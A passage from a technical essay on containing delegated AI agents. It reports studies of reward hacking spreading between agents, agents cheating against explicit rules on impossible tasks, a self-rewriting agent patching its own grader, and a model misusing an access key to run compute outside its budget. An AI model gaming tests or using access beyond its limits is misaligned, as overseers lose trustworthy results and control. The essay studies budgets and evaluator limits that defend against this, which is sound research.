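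Even then, the model may learn an objective that produces good results in training but differs from the one its trainer intended. Suppose the agent rewards the tuning model for reaching 85% and penalizes a sixth attempt, but every practice task is easy enough to finish within five. A model that has learned "stop after five attempts" and one that has learned "stop at 85%" then behave identically, so they earn the same reward. They behave differently only on a harder task, where the second model continues past five attempts.

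Hu and colleagues' second experiment shows how hard it can be to trace a habit to its source. They trained the models on synthetic documents about the testing software instead of mentioning its weaknesses in the prompt, then gave them ordinary instruction training and the same kind of reinforcement learning as before. All four models learned to exploit the tests. When they omitted either the documents or the reinforcement learning, the resulting models passed almost no hacking on to other agents. The documents only described how the software worked, and the reward depended only on whether programs passed the tests, so someone who reviewed either one alone could easily have missed the problem.

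### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that work together read each other's code and plans, so one agent's reward hacking can influence the others. To measure this, Hu and colleagues collected passing programs written by two of their trained models, with 14 and 12 billion parameters. They showed several of one model's programs to a second agent, which had not had this training, and asked it to solve a new problem. A program counted as a hack if it contained a known exploit, passed the weak tests and failed a stricter evaluation.

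The table gives results for the 14-billion-parameter source. The last column covers only cases where the agent's first program failed and the agent tried again after seeing the test results.

| Second agent | Hacked at first attempt, 3 example programs | Hacked at first attempt, 10 example programs | Hacked after a failed first attempt, 10 example programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 76.5% | 80.6% |
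| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 84.9% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 17.4% | 44.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2% | 40.9% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 24.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.3% |

A small model could therefore influence much stronger ones. GPT-5.5 seems almost immune on its first attempt, but it hacked in about a quarter of the cases where it had failed and tried again. Low hacking rates aren't always reassuring, because some models may lack the skill to copy the exploit.

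Violations can also spread through a lead agent's instructions, as easily as limits can. The source models had been trained only as coders, but when Hu and colleagues had the larger one write plans for other agents, the plans sometimes included the exploit. With one attempt per problem, agents following these plans hacked on 0.2% to 16% of problems, depending on the model. The highest rate was 41% when both planner and coder could revise their work. Agents following an ordinary planner's plans almost never hacked.

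Task difficulty partly determines whether hacking keeps spreading after the source leaves. Suppose each agent in a chain learns from $k$ passing programs written by the previous agent, and a small share $x$ of those programs are hacks. Let $\theta_1$ be the probability that an agent hacks after seeing exactly one hack, and $u_0$ the probability that it passes after seeing none.

1. The probability that one of the $k$ examples is a hack is about $kx$.
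2. The next agent therefore produces a hack with probability of about $k\theta_1 x$.
3. It produces a passing program with probability of about $u_0$, so the share of hacks among its passing programs is

$$x_{\text{next}} \approx \frac{k\,\theta_1}{u_0}\,x$$

With five examples and $\theta_1 = 5\%$, an agent that passes half the problems honestly has a factor of 0.5, so the share of hacks halves at each step. If it passes only a tenth because the problems are hard, the factor is 2.5 and the share grows. Hu and colleagues' chains broadly followed this pattern. Across all the problems, honest solutions diluted the hacks, but on hard problems hacking persisted in several chains after its source was gone. In one set of chains that used Gemini 3.1 Pro, hacking increased, and the comments justifying the exploit became more frequent and more persuasive.

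A lead agent can make this worse by choosing helpers on their record. Hu and colleagues had a lead agent assign each problem to one of four coders, after seeing their past programs and how often they had passed. Several lead agents chose the hacking coder more often than an honest version of the same model. They selected for passing the tests, which the hacking coder did more often, so they favored hacking without having to hack anything themselves. When an agent combined several coders' programs, the final program was almost never a hack if an honest coder's program had also passed.

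Vaid studied a harsher situation, in which honest agents could not succeed because each programming problem had one incorrect test that every correct program failed. Vaid prohibited agents from writing code to suit particular tests and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents in total, most running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

In teams that shared a record of submissions, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions which said that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. With that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams whose instructions omitted it. Describing how the scoring worked was therefore enough to weaken an explicit rule, even for agents without teammates.

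Rejecting a cheat did not fully stop it from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw those cheats still cheated. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat works partly as permission and partly as a demonstration. The experiments support both ideas, because agents copied identical code more often when it was labeled "accepted", but many also copied it when it was labeled "rejected".

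Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw its six neighbours' previous code without labels. Vaid set up one agent in each network to cheat in every round. When honest agents posted no warnings, the share of agents cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents kept the share at 12%.

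The cheating didn't last long once the examples were gone. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. In a separate test, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again later in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that hadn't seen one. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. A model trained on such examples might keep cheating for longer, but Vaid didn't train any models.

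Because Vaid's problems were impossible to solve honestly, these rates don't estimate how often agents cheat in ordinary work. They also vary greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 saw accepted cheats in 84 cases and reported the incorrect test every time.

### A research agent that rewrites its own code

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, found that an agent hacked its reward less as it spent days rewriting itself to score higher, which suggests that delegation does not always increase reward hacking. Their system changes the agent's scaffolding, the code that surrounds the language model and determines what the agent tries next, what it remembers and which result it submits. The model itself, Gemini 3 Flash, stayed the same.

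The system has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent uses a public score to improve programs for a set of tasks, then submits one program for each task. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the research agent's code. The system then runs the new version on every task, scores each submitted program on private data that the research agent never sees, and averages these scores into a single grade.

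The system keeps a rewrite only if it beats the best grade so far. Every version has the same budget for each task, covering both the language model and the programs it runs, so a rewrite can't get a better grade just by using more resources.

In eight days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and the system kept seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for a research agent that people had developed over two years. But the outer loop had used the private scores to choose among the rewrites, so those scores no longer counted as unseen. Srikanth and colleagues therefore tested the final agent on four outside benchmarks not used in the selection, and it matched or beat the human-designed agent on all of them.

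The researchers measured reward hacking on tasks from KernelBench, which the system had never used. On these tasks, as in SpecBench's earlier experiments, an agent sees each program's speed only in isolation. The researchers tested 38 combinations of a program and a model trained with it. They counted a combination as reward hacking if the program ran more than 2% faster in isolation but, in training, either crashed or kept less than half of that speedup.

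| Agent | Reward-hacking rate | Approximate cases out of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 55% | 21 |
| Best version after 47 rewrites | 39% | 15 |
| Final version, after 85 rewrites | 32% | 12 |
| Human-designed agent | 39% | 15 |

The fall from 21 cases to 12 is fairly good evidence of a real change. The final agent's lead over the human-designed one is only three cases, which could easily be chance. The rate would also fall if an agent found fewer speedups, because a program can count as a hack only if it runs faster in isolation.

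Srikanth and colleagues did not identify which rewrites reduced the hacking. One plausible cause is that the final agent reminds the model in every coding prompt that a private test will score its work and that it should prefer robust solutions. The agent also tries several strategies instead of always building on the highest-scoring attempt. The new penalty for suspiciously high scores can't be the reason, because it never changed which program the agent submitted.

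One rewrite shows that the agent was not fully separated from its grader. A task's private scoring script crashed whenever a single test case failed, and the final agent's code includes a patch that prevents this. The patch fixes a real bug, but it also protects the agent's own grade, and a different patch to the same script could have raised that grade undeservedly.

The private grade still clearly affected which rewrites survived. About a quarter of the rewrites that received a grade and lost had beaten the current best version on the public score. If the outer loop had selected by the public score instead, it could have accepted those rewrites, and the hacking rate might not have fallen.

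## Compute budgets that cover delegated work

Srikanth and colleagues' research agent had a compute budget that also covered the program it handed work to, so delegating saved none of the budget. The same arrangement can cover an agent whose helpers start their own helpers, if any computing time an agent or helper grants is deducted from its own budget.

Several systems from 2026 set a total limit on computation, mostly because their designers wanted to prevent runaway bills. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a team that ran four research agents, two of which got stuck asking each other for clarification. The loop lasted eleven days and cost $47,000.

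### The conservation rule

What an agent spends plus what it grants its helpers may not exceed what it was given. Talluri, Anne and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation*, require this of every agent $A$:

$$c_A + \sum_{h \in H_A} B_h \;\le\; B_A$$

$B_A$ is the agent's budget, $c_A$ is the amount the agent uses itself, and $H_A$ is the set of helpers it starts directly. A budget can limit several quantities, such as seconds, tool calls and tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). The rule then has to hold for each quantity.

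If every agent obeys the rule, the whole tree of helpers stays within the first agent's budget. Let $T_A$ be the total spending of $A$ and everything below it. The proof that $T_A \le B_A$ works upwards from the bottom of the tree:

1. A helper that starts no others spends only $c_A$, and the rule gives $c_A \le B_A$.
2. Now take an agent whose helpers all stay within their budgets, counting everything below them. Its total is $T_A = c_A + \sum T_h$, which is at most $c_A + \sum B_h$.
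3. By the conservation rule, that sum is at most $B_A$.
4. Repeating the argument one level at a time eventually reaches the first agent.

The rule has to include the agent's own use. If only its grants had to fit within the budget, an agent with 100 hours could use all 100 and also grant 100 to a helper, which could do the same. A chain of five agents could then use 500 hours. The agent's own use is easy to overlook. In an illustration by Talluri and colleagues, three helpers receive all 30 of the lead agent's iterations and all 100 of its tool calls, so under the full rule the lead agent would have none left.

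### One hundred GPU-hours

Suppose the engineer gives the agent 100 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour on one graphics processor). Each configuration of the classifier takes three minutes to train, so a sweep of 1,000 configurations needs 50 hours. The agent gives 50 hours to the sweep and 20 to each of two subagents, and keeps 10 for itself.

| Event | Agent | Sweep | Subagent A | Subagent B | Total |
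|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent makes its grants | 10 | 50 | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| Subagent A finishes after 12 hours and returns 8 | 18 | 50 | 12 | 20 | 100 |
| The sweep crashes after 30 hours and loses its results, and the agent adds 8 hours for a retry | 10 | 58 | 12 | 20 | 100 |
| All work ends, with 4 of the agent's hours unused | 6 | 58 | 12 | 20 | 96 |

The retry can use 28 hours, the 20 left in the sweep's grant plus the 8 that subagent A returned, which is enough for 560 configurations. If each retry got a new 50 hours instead, the sweep would use 80 hours and the total would be 118.

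Subagent B can start its own helpers without affecting anyone else. If it gives 15 hours to a helper, it has 5 left, and its column still shows 20.

### Keeping the count correct

In Ye and Tan's system, a contract sets an agent's inputs, outputs, tools, deadline, success conditions and budget. The lead agent typically holds back 10–15% of the total budget as a reserve, and helpers return any unused budget to a shared pool. Ye and Tan tested delegation on 50 research topics, with one agent gathering information, another analysing it and a third writing the report. The budgets granted to agents never added up to more than the total, but an agent could still exceed its own budget. One used 56,000 tokens of a 40,000-token budget before the system stopped it.

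The most striking result comes from another experiment, in which one agent wrote code for 70 problems and a second reviewed it. With contracts, average use was 90% lower, at 3,461 tokens instead of 34,606. The success rate was also lower, at 52.9% instead of 60.0%, though that could be chance. The budget was 50,000 tokens, more than 14 times the average use with contracts, so the agents can rarely have reached it. The agents with contracts also had at most three rounds of revision instead of six, and their prompts included the remaining budget. Those two differences probably explain most of the reduction.

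Talluri and colleagues' software checks the planned tree of subagents once, before any model runs, and rejects the plan if the budgets don't fit. An agent that decides partway through to start another subagent would need a new check.

The proof assumes that every tool call uses a fixed, known amount of the budget. When that amount varies, the paper shows only that usage stays within the budget on average, and it bounds the chance of an overrun. For 50 steps of up to 6,000 tokens each, the chance of using double a 100,000-token budget is at most about 1 in 67,000. The bound gives little assurance against a 20% overrun, since it limits that chance only to 64%. The system completed all five small test pipelines, including two with deliberate failures, but these tests simulated the coding environment.

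Even a correct set of grants can fail if two helpers share a balance, because both might see one hour left and each spend it. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases of agents overrunning their budgets, from 21 software projects. In a wider catalogue of 110 reports, 11 are attributed to this kind of delegation failure, although two people who sorted the reports by cause agreed only moderately.

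Khan's remedy uses Rust, a programming language whose compiler can ensure that a program uses a value at most once. After an agent hands part of its budget to a helper, any code that tries to spend that part again won't compile. In Khan's test, a program that let helpers share a balance without a lock overspent in all 30 runs. Three safer versions, including an ordinary Python counter with a lock, never overspent in 30 runs each. Enforcing the budget therefore doesn't require a special language, but Khan's design protects against a programmer who forgets the lock, though only within a single running program.

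When helpers run on separate machines, a lost connection can hide how much compute they have used. Suppose the sweep in the example had lost contact after 30 hours instead of crashing. The agent waits a while, takes back the 20 hours that appear unused, and uses them for the retry, but the original sweep runs to the end. The two sweeps use 78 hours between them, which brings the total to 116.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, prevent this by never refunding hours just because of a timeout. The hours stay charged until someone has proof that the work happened or that it no longer can. Without such proof, an administrator can only write the hours off, so some of the budget may go to waste. Zhu and Wang also prove that if two disconnected groups of helpers are both free to spend the same unallocated hour, they risk spending it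 twice. To avoid this, someone has to divide the budget before the connection fails.

They checked all 16,592 reachable states of a small model of the system and found no violation. They also ran ten scenarios on real databases, killing processes nine times, and the budget held in each. When they put timeout refunds back in, their checks caught the double spending. The tests didn't involve a language model, so they are evidence about the bookkeeping, not about how agents behave under it.

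*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) sets ceilings on compute cost and five other things: delegation depth, potential damage, irreversible effects, data sensitivity, and combinations of actions across different domains. A ceiling cannot rise when an agent delegates to a helper, and software outside the model enforces it. All 99 test scenarios, with chains of two to eight handoffs, had the expected outcome. In separate attack tests, the system blocked an action beyond the permitted depth and a third money transfer when the ceiling was two. It allowed an attack split across two sessions, because its record of earlier actions resets each session.

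Of these ceilings, only the one on compute would do much to limit the engineer's sweep, which is one level deep and has no irreversible effects. Muruaga also proves that no helper can reach more resources than the agent that started it. This is weaker than conservation, because twenty helpers could each stay below their parent's ceiling and together use far more than it allows. Ruling this out requires adding up the helpers' budgets.

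### One expensive call

Ye and Tan point out that a language model's token use is usually known for certain only after a call finishes. Their monitor can block the next call but can't shorten the current one, so a single call can exceed the budget.

If a call uses at most $m$ units of compute and the system checks only that some budget remains, one call can exceed the budget by almost $m$, and $k$ simultaneous calls by almost $km$. For example, if twenty subagents share the last 1,000 tokens of a budget, each could start a 6,000-token call, and together they could use 120,000 tokens.

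The remedy is to reserve the maximum a call could cost before it starts, then refund whatever it doesn't spend. Zhu and Wang require a maximum charge that the receiving service enforces. Khan's system reserves an estimate. By default, it sets aside four to six times the actual cost, which can leave helpers waiting while most of the budget is unspent. More exact estimates add roughly one to two seconds per call. Khan's guarantee excludes models that reason at length before answering, because providers charge for hidden reasoning tokens that the ordinary output limit doesn't cover. For those models, Khan recommends relying mainly on the provider's controls.

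Sweeps are easier to limit than conversations with a model because a cluster manager can measure a training job while it runs and stop it when it has used its 50 hours.

### How much selection a GPU-hour buys

Even with perfect bookkeeping, the retried sweep in the example still chose among 560 configurations, 112 times the engineer's limit of five. To allow only five three-minute training runs, the budget would have to be 15 minutes, which leaves nothing for the rest of the job.

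The amount of selection also depends on how efficiently the agent uses its hours. If each configuration takes three minutes, the agent can try 1,000 in 50 hours, and choosing the best applies up to 5.91 nats of optimization. A training method ten times as fast raises this to 10,000 configurations and up to 8.21 nats. A search program that learns from earlier trials may apply even more optimization in the same time.

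The harm from the extra efficiency depends on what is wrong with the score. In the engineer's example, all configurations are equally good and the top scorer is just lucky. The top score is about 86% among 1,000 configurations and about 86.7% among 10,000, so the overestimate hardly grows. But if one configuration in a thousand is an exploit that beats every legitimate one, the larger sweep is almost certain to select an exploit.

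A fixed budget also provides more capability each year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Earlier estimates cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025) range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance. The rate is uncertain, but even the lowest estimate would make a fixed budget much looser within a few years.

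If prices fall 13-fold a year, a fixed sum of money buys 169 times as much after two years. An agent that spends the money on sampling answers and keeps the best one then gets about 5.1 more nats of selection.

Changing the unit of a compute budget slows how quickly it loosens over time. Lower rental prices loosen a budget in dollars but not one in GPU-hours, and faster chips loosen a budget in GPU-hours but not one in arithmetic operations. Better algorithms loosen all three. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Anyone who wants a compute budget to keep the same effect therefore has to keep lowering it, without knowing exactly how fast.

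### Computation that no budget records

An agent can also benefit from computation done before its budget began. If it asks a trained model which settings usually work for spam filters, the budget counts perhaps a minute of processor time but not the training behind the answer. The agent doesn't need expensive hardware for this. According to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics processor are at most about a year behind the leading models.

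Leaving that training out of the count usually does no harm if the limit is meant to keep the validation score reliable. It matters much more if the limit is meant to keep the agent from becoming too capable, because the agent can acquire in minutes what it could not have trained within its budget.

Current computation can also go uncounted. Zhu and Wang's guarantee assumes that an agent has no password or connection that bypasses the accounting system. A coding agent with internet access might find a cloud account that someone left logged in, or a free service that runs code. When GPT-5.1 Codex Max misused an OpenAI access key in PostTrainBench, the extra work ran on OpenAI's processors, so it didn't count toward the ten-hour limit.

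New sessions create a similar gap. If every session starts with a new budget of 100 hours, an agent that can arrange ten sessions has 1,000. Finding such gaps requires monitoring actual compute use, because the accounts can balance even when the agent is using compute they don't record.

### When a crude cap is enough

A crude compute cap still limits the worst case when every candidate requires a substantial minimum amount of compute. If no method can train the classifier in less than 18 seconds, 100 GPU-hours allow at most 20,000 configurations, however clever the agent is. At the original three minutes each, they allow 2,000. For independent draws, this tenfold increase adds only 2.3 nats of optimization, so the engineer can misjudge the training time by a factor of ten and still have a meaningful bound.

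The reply is also convincing when the feared outcome itself requires a lot of computation. An H100 that performs $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations per second completes about $1.4 \times 10^{20}$ in 100 hours. Kaplan reports that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train. Training a model with even a hundredth of that, $10^{24}$ operations, would take about 7,000 times the engineer's budget. The cap therefore stops the agent from training such a model, though not from calling one. It would also have ended the $47,000 loop long before the eleventh day.

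A compute cap does little to limit optimization when candidates take little compute to produce and score. Once a sweep has trained 1,000 classifiers and stored their predictions on the validation examples, the agent can average the predictions of any two and score the result. Scoring all 499,500 pairs takes an ordinary processor seconds or minutes because it involves no further training. The number of evaluations grows about 500-fold, while the GPU-hours barely change. Writing the lookup table that Codex used in place of a compiler also took very little computation. A budget small enough to prevent the pair search or the lookup table would be far too small to train the classifier.

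## Limits on feedback from the evaluator

Searching over pairs of stored classifiers uses very little of a compute budget, but each of the 499,500 pairs still needs a score on the validation examples. So does every configuration in a sweep and every model a subagent submits. A search can fit the noise in the evaluation data only by using information about that data, however people and programs divide the work. If the search can reach the data only through an evaluator, the evaluator can enforce a feedback budget, which caps how much information about the data the search can receive without limiting how much it searches.

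A limit on feedback from the evaluator applies whether the agent does the search itself or calls a tool to do it. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) defines a measure of how much an analyst has learned about a dataset and proves that further processing never increases it. A thousand extra training runs therefore reveal nothing more about the validation examples unless someone scores the results. The paper also proves that limiting how much the analyst learns at each step limits the total, even when each step depends on the ones before.

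### Counting the possible results

Suppose a search must end in one of a finite list of models, and someone could have written the list before seeing the evaluation data. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, use a standard bound for this case. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every model on the list satisfies

$$|\text{validation score} - \text{true score}| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|M|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

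The true score is the model's average score on an endless supply of fresh examples of the same kind. $M$ is a set of $|M|$ descriptions, such as settings for a training script, each of which determines one model. The evaluation set has $n$ independent examples, each scored between 0 and 1, as with accuracy. $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the bound fails.

The proof takes two steps:

1. For one model chosen without the evaluation data, Hoeffding's inequality says that the two scores differ by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$.
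2. The chance that this happens to any of $|M|$ models is at most $|M|$ times as large. Setting $2|M|e^{-2n\varepsilon^2} = \delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the bound.

Suppose the engineer has 5,000 validation examples instead of 1,000 and accepts a 5% chance of failure. For five configurations fixed in advance, the bound is $\sqrt{\ln(200)/10{,}000}$, or 2.3 percentage points. For 1,000 configurations, it is 3.3 points. The bound grows by only one point with 200 times as many candidates because it depends on the logarithm of their number. Adding all the pairs brings the list to 500,500 models and the bound to 4.1 points.

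If every configuration is right on 82% of new mail, the best of 1,000 would typically score about 83.8% on 5,000 examples. That would be an overestimate of 1.8 points, within the guaranteed bound of 3.3. With the original 1,000 examples, the overestimate was 4 points and the bound was 7.3. An engineer who cares only about a reliable score could therefore permit the sweep and collect more examples.

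### When scores shape the next candidate

A fixed grid of 1,000 configurations meets the condition that the list exists before anyone uses the data. A Bayesian optimizer doesn't meet it, because its later candidates depend on earlier scores and so partly on the validation examples. The bound still applies if the list includes every candidate the search could reach under any sequence of scores, but that list grows very fast. With 5,000 examples, accuracy can take 5,001 values. The fifth candidate in an adaptive search can depend on four earlier scores, so it could be any of $5{,}001^4$ models, and the bound rises from 2.3 points to 6.1.

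The table applies the same counting to several kinds of feedback, with 5,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$.

| What reaches the search | Possible final models | Bound (points) |
|---|---|---|
| The winner of five fixed candidates | 5 | 2.3 |
| The winner of 1,000 fixed candidates | 1,000 | 3.3 |
| The winner of a sweep of 1,000, then of a second sweep planned around it | About 1 million | 4.2 |
| 50 answers of "improved" or "not improved", at most 7 of them "improved" | About 14 million | 4.7 |
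| 50 such answers with no cap on improvements | $2^{49}$ | 6.1 |
| Full scores for 50 adaptive candidates | $5{,}001^{49}$ | 20.5 |
| Full scores for 1,000 adaptive candidates | $5{,}001^{999}$ | 92 |

These are worst cases, but a simple attack shows that full scores can be dangerous. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attacker who submits random yes-or-no predictions, keeps the sets that score better than chance, and then submits their majority vote. The vote adds up the small advantages of these sets, and after $k$ submissions it inflates the score by an amount roughly proportional to $\sqrt{k/n}$. For candidates fixed in advance, the error grows only as $\sqrt{\ln k/n}$. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (Zheng, 2015) reports a version of the attack on 1,000 hidden labels, in which the score rose from 50% to about 80% within 1,000 submissions. The predictions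 would still be no better than guesses on new data.

Ordinary searches seem to do much less damage. Blum and Hardt also examined 1,785 submissions to a real machine-learning competition on Kaggle and found little overfitting, even though participants saw precise scores.

### Answering "improved" or "not improved"

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, publishes a new score only when a submission beats the previous best by a set margin. Bertran and colleagues' version never publishes a score:

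1. Before the search starts, someone fixes a maximum number of queries and a maximum number of improvements, here 50 and 7.
2. The agent trains a model and submits it.
3. The evaluator scores the model on the validation examples and compares it with the best so far.
4. If the new model is better, it becomes the best so far and the evaluator returns "improved". Otherwise the evaluator returns "not improved".
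5. The search ends after the fiftieth query or the seventh improvement, whichever comes first.

To bound the error, imagine running the agent once for every possible sequence of answers, whatever the validation data would really have produced. Each sequence leads to one model, so the complete list of models exists before anyone looks at the data. The first answer is always "improved", because there is nothing to beat yet. The seventh improvement can therefore arise in at most $\binom{49}{6}$ ways, or about 14 million. In general, for the $j$-th improvement in at most $T$ queries,

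$$\varepsilon_j = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N_j/\delta_j)}{2n}}, \qquad N_j = \binom{T-1}{j-1}$$

where $\delta_j$ is the share of the 5% allotted to that improvement, here one seventh. With 5,000 examples the bound is 2.4 points for the first improvement and 4.7 for the seventh.

Both caps are necessary. If an agent could submit bare predictions without limit, it could change one prediction at a time and keep each change the evaluator reported as an improvement. About 5,000 queries would reveal every label.

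The guarantee also needs a lot of data. Keeping the seventh improvement's score within one point of its true value would take about 110,000 validation examples. *Certified Long-Horizon Code Agent Evolution via Validation-Gated Skill Optimization* (2026) uses similar reasoning to calculate validation set size from the number of changes a system may accept.

Bertran and colleagues tested whether agents search worse with so little feedback, using eight datasets that covered tables, text, images, language modeling, image generation and reward modeling. Claude Opus agents edited training code and submitted models, receiving full scores in some runs and only the ladder's answers in others. The ladder runs matched or slightly beat the full-score runs on all eight datasets, measured on holdout data that no agent saw. Bertran and colleagues suggest that the agents were mostly choosing between quite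 different strategies, so they only needed to know which was better. On the five classification datasets, the validation and holdout scores differed by at most 1.9 points.

The full-score agents didn't overfit noticeably either, so the experiment shows that restricting feedback did little harm, but not that it prevented overfitting.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports results from a longer search, in which a small language model proposed up to eight changes per round, for 200 rounds, to a program that classifies types of forest. When the system always accepted the change with the largest gain on 2,000 evaluation examples, 75 of about 390 accepted changes did not improve performance on separate data. The paper's alternative, REUSE, returns only which change it accepted, if any, and requires stronger evidence as the number of possible decision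 histories grows. After three acceptances in 99 rounds, for example, about 80 million histories are possible, and REUSE divides its permitted error among them.

REUSE accepted about 96 changes in 30 runs, and all of them were real improvements. Sun and colleagues argue that restricting feedback isn't enough, because the decisions also carry information. The ladder's bound counts its decisions, but the ladder accepts any model that scores one example higher, so a single reported improvement can still be luck. However, the false acceptances did little damage to the final programs. Accuracy rose by 7.04 points under the simple rule and 7.02 under REUSE, and the simple rule overstated its gain by only 0.43 points.

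Letting an agent see the evaluation examples may matter more than how precise its score is. Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *VHarness-SRSI*, had an agent improve the code around a video-understanding model and varied only what the agent could see. When it saw which questions the model had answered correctly, plus counts such as the number of video frames used, validation accuracy exceeded held-out accuracy by 2.0 points on average. When it could also read the questions and watch the videos, the gap was 3.2 points. There was no gap for code that people had written without the validation data.

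An agent with a feedback budget can still learn why its attempts fail by studying the training data in full. In *VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), the optimizer reads complete records of failed training tasks but never sees the content of its 50 validation tasks. Letting a self-revising optimizer test its edits on training tasks raised the final test accuracy from 31.8% to 41.1%. The optimizer does, however, receive the identifiers of the validation tasks that each edit fixed or broke. An accuracy figure for 50 tasks carries at most 5.7 bits, while a list that marks each task as fixed, broken or unchanged can carry up to 79.

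### Strategies that fit in 32 tokens

Another way to limit information is to restrict what leaves the search. In Bertran and colleagues' second experiment, an agent called the explorer saw full scores as it searched. Each time it reached a new best result, another agent summarized the strategy in at most 32 or 64 tokens. A third agent, the reproducer, got only that summary, the training data and some starter code. It couldn't see the validation data or the explorer's code, so anything the explorer had learned about the validation examples had to pass through the summary.

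With either summary length, the reproducer came close enough to the explorer's validation score in 38 of 41 cases. The three failures were on two image-classification datasets. Reproducers with a blank summary did only about as well as the explorer's first attempt, so the summaries carried useful information. For one language model with about 30 non-default settings, performance was maintained with a 16-token summary but fell sharply with an eight-token one, which left out details such as the batch size.

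This result helps explain why years of benchmark reuse have caused less overfitting than theory allows. A short message can start an enormous search, as the comparison between quantilizers and short outputs showed, but it can't describe the quirks of thousands of validation examples. But the formal guarantee is much weaker than the experiment suggests. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, counting every possible 32-token message gives a bound of about 20 points with 5,000 examples. Bertran and colleagues call this count loose because real summaries use a small part of the vocabulary. The bound also applies directly only to the reproducer's model, not to the explorer's.

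To test whether the method would fail when it should, they encouraged explorers to overfit by giving them the validation examples and telling them to maximize validation accuracy. In several tasks they also shrank the validation set or added wrong labels. Many explorers trained on the validation examples. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was better than the holdout result by a relative margin of more than 10%. Reproducers with 128-token summaries fell short of the explorer in all 38 cases (100% sensitivity) and in 6 of the other 64 (91% specificity).

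These were flagrant cases, and the test would probably miss the engineer's sweep. Naming the luckiest of 1,000 configurations takes only about 10 bits, so a short summary can tell the reproducer which one to train. If the reproducer trained it in the same way, it would get the same lucky 86%. Even if retraining brought the score back to 82%, the test would count this as a match, because it allows the explorer a relative lead of up to 5%.

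### Evaluations spent on validation or on search

A feedback budget limits information, while an evaluation budget limits uses of the scorer, and the two can conflict. *RoboPhD* (Borthwick, Ash and Galczak, 2026) compares systems that use a language model to improve other agents and programs. Every system had 1,500 evaluations, each a run of one candidate on one example. Two of the systems, GEPA and an adaptation of Karpathy's autoresearch, spend part of this budget checking candidates on a fixed validation set.

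Reducing that set from 200 examples to 100 improved the final test result in all eight comparisons. On the three benchmarks scored by accuracy, the gains ranged from 1.0 to 9.1 points. Borthwick and colleagues attribute the gains to broader search, because GEPA could check about 13 candidates instead of seven.

RoboPhD has no validation set. In each round, three agents compete on 20 randomly drawn training examples, and the system updates their Elo ratings, as used in chess. Error reports from the same runs are used to design the next agent. A test of 20 examples is very noisy. If the three agents' true accuracies are 70%, 69% and 68%, the best one comes first in only 45% of rounds, compared with 33% by chance. However, the ratings accumulate evidence over many rounds.

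RoboPhD beat both other systems on three of four benchmarks. Borthwick and colleagues conclude that the best size for a validation set shrinks towards zero when evaluations are scarce. However, they extrapolate from only two sizes, and RoboPhD also differs from the other systems in other ways. Without its step for testing and revising each new agent, RoboPhD's accuracy on financial questions fell from 50.4% to 41.2%, below autoresearch's 48.2%.

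A small validation set can therefore lead to a better program whose validation score is nearly useless as a guarantee. With 100 examples, even the ladder's bound would be 33 points. Scoring only the final classifier on fresh data, as suggested earlier for the sweep, still gives a reliable figure. With 5,000 fresh examples, the bound for that one model is 1.9 points.

Held-out evaluation works only as long as nobody acts on the result. *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (Ding, Shen and colleagues, 2026) states that a held-out result becomes feedback once it guides a revision, and that the revision then needs fresh held-out data. The research system in *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (Jin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) replaces its current best program only when a new one also does better on held-out data. This check is sensible, but each decision reveals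 up to one bit about the held-out data and should count against a feedback budget.

### Closing other routes and keeping one count

All these bounds assume that the evaluation data can influence the search only through the evaluator's answers. In the original example, the engineer's script reads the validation file directly, so a feedback budget would be useless until the engineer moved the file somewhere the agent and its helpers couldn't reach. Bertran and colleagues enforced this separation in software instead of relying on instructions, by keeping the validation examples out of the agents' workspace and accepting submissions through a separate program.

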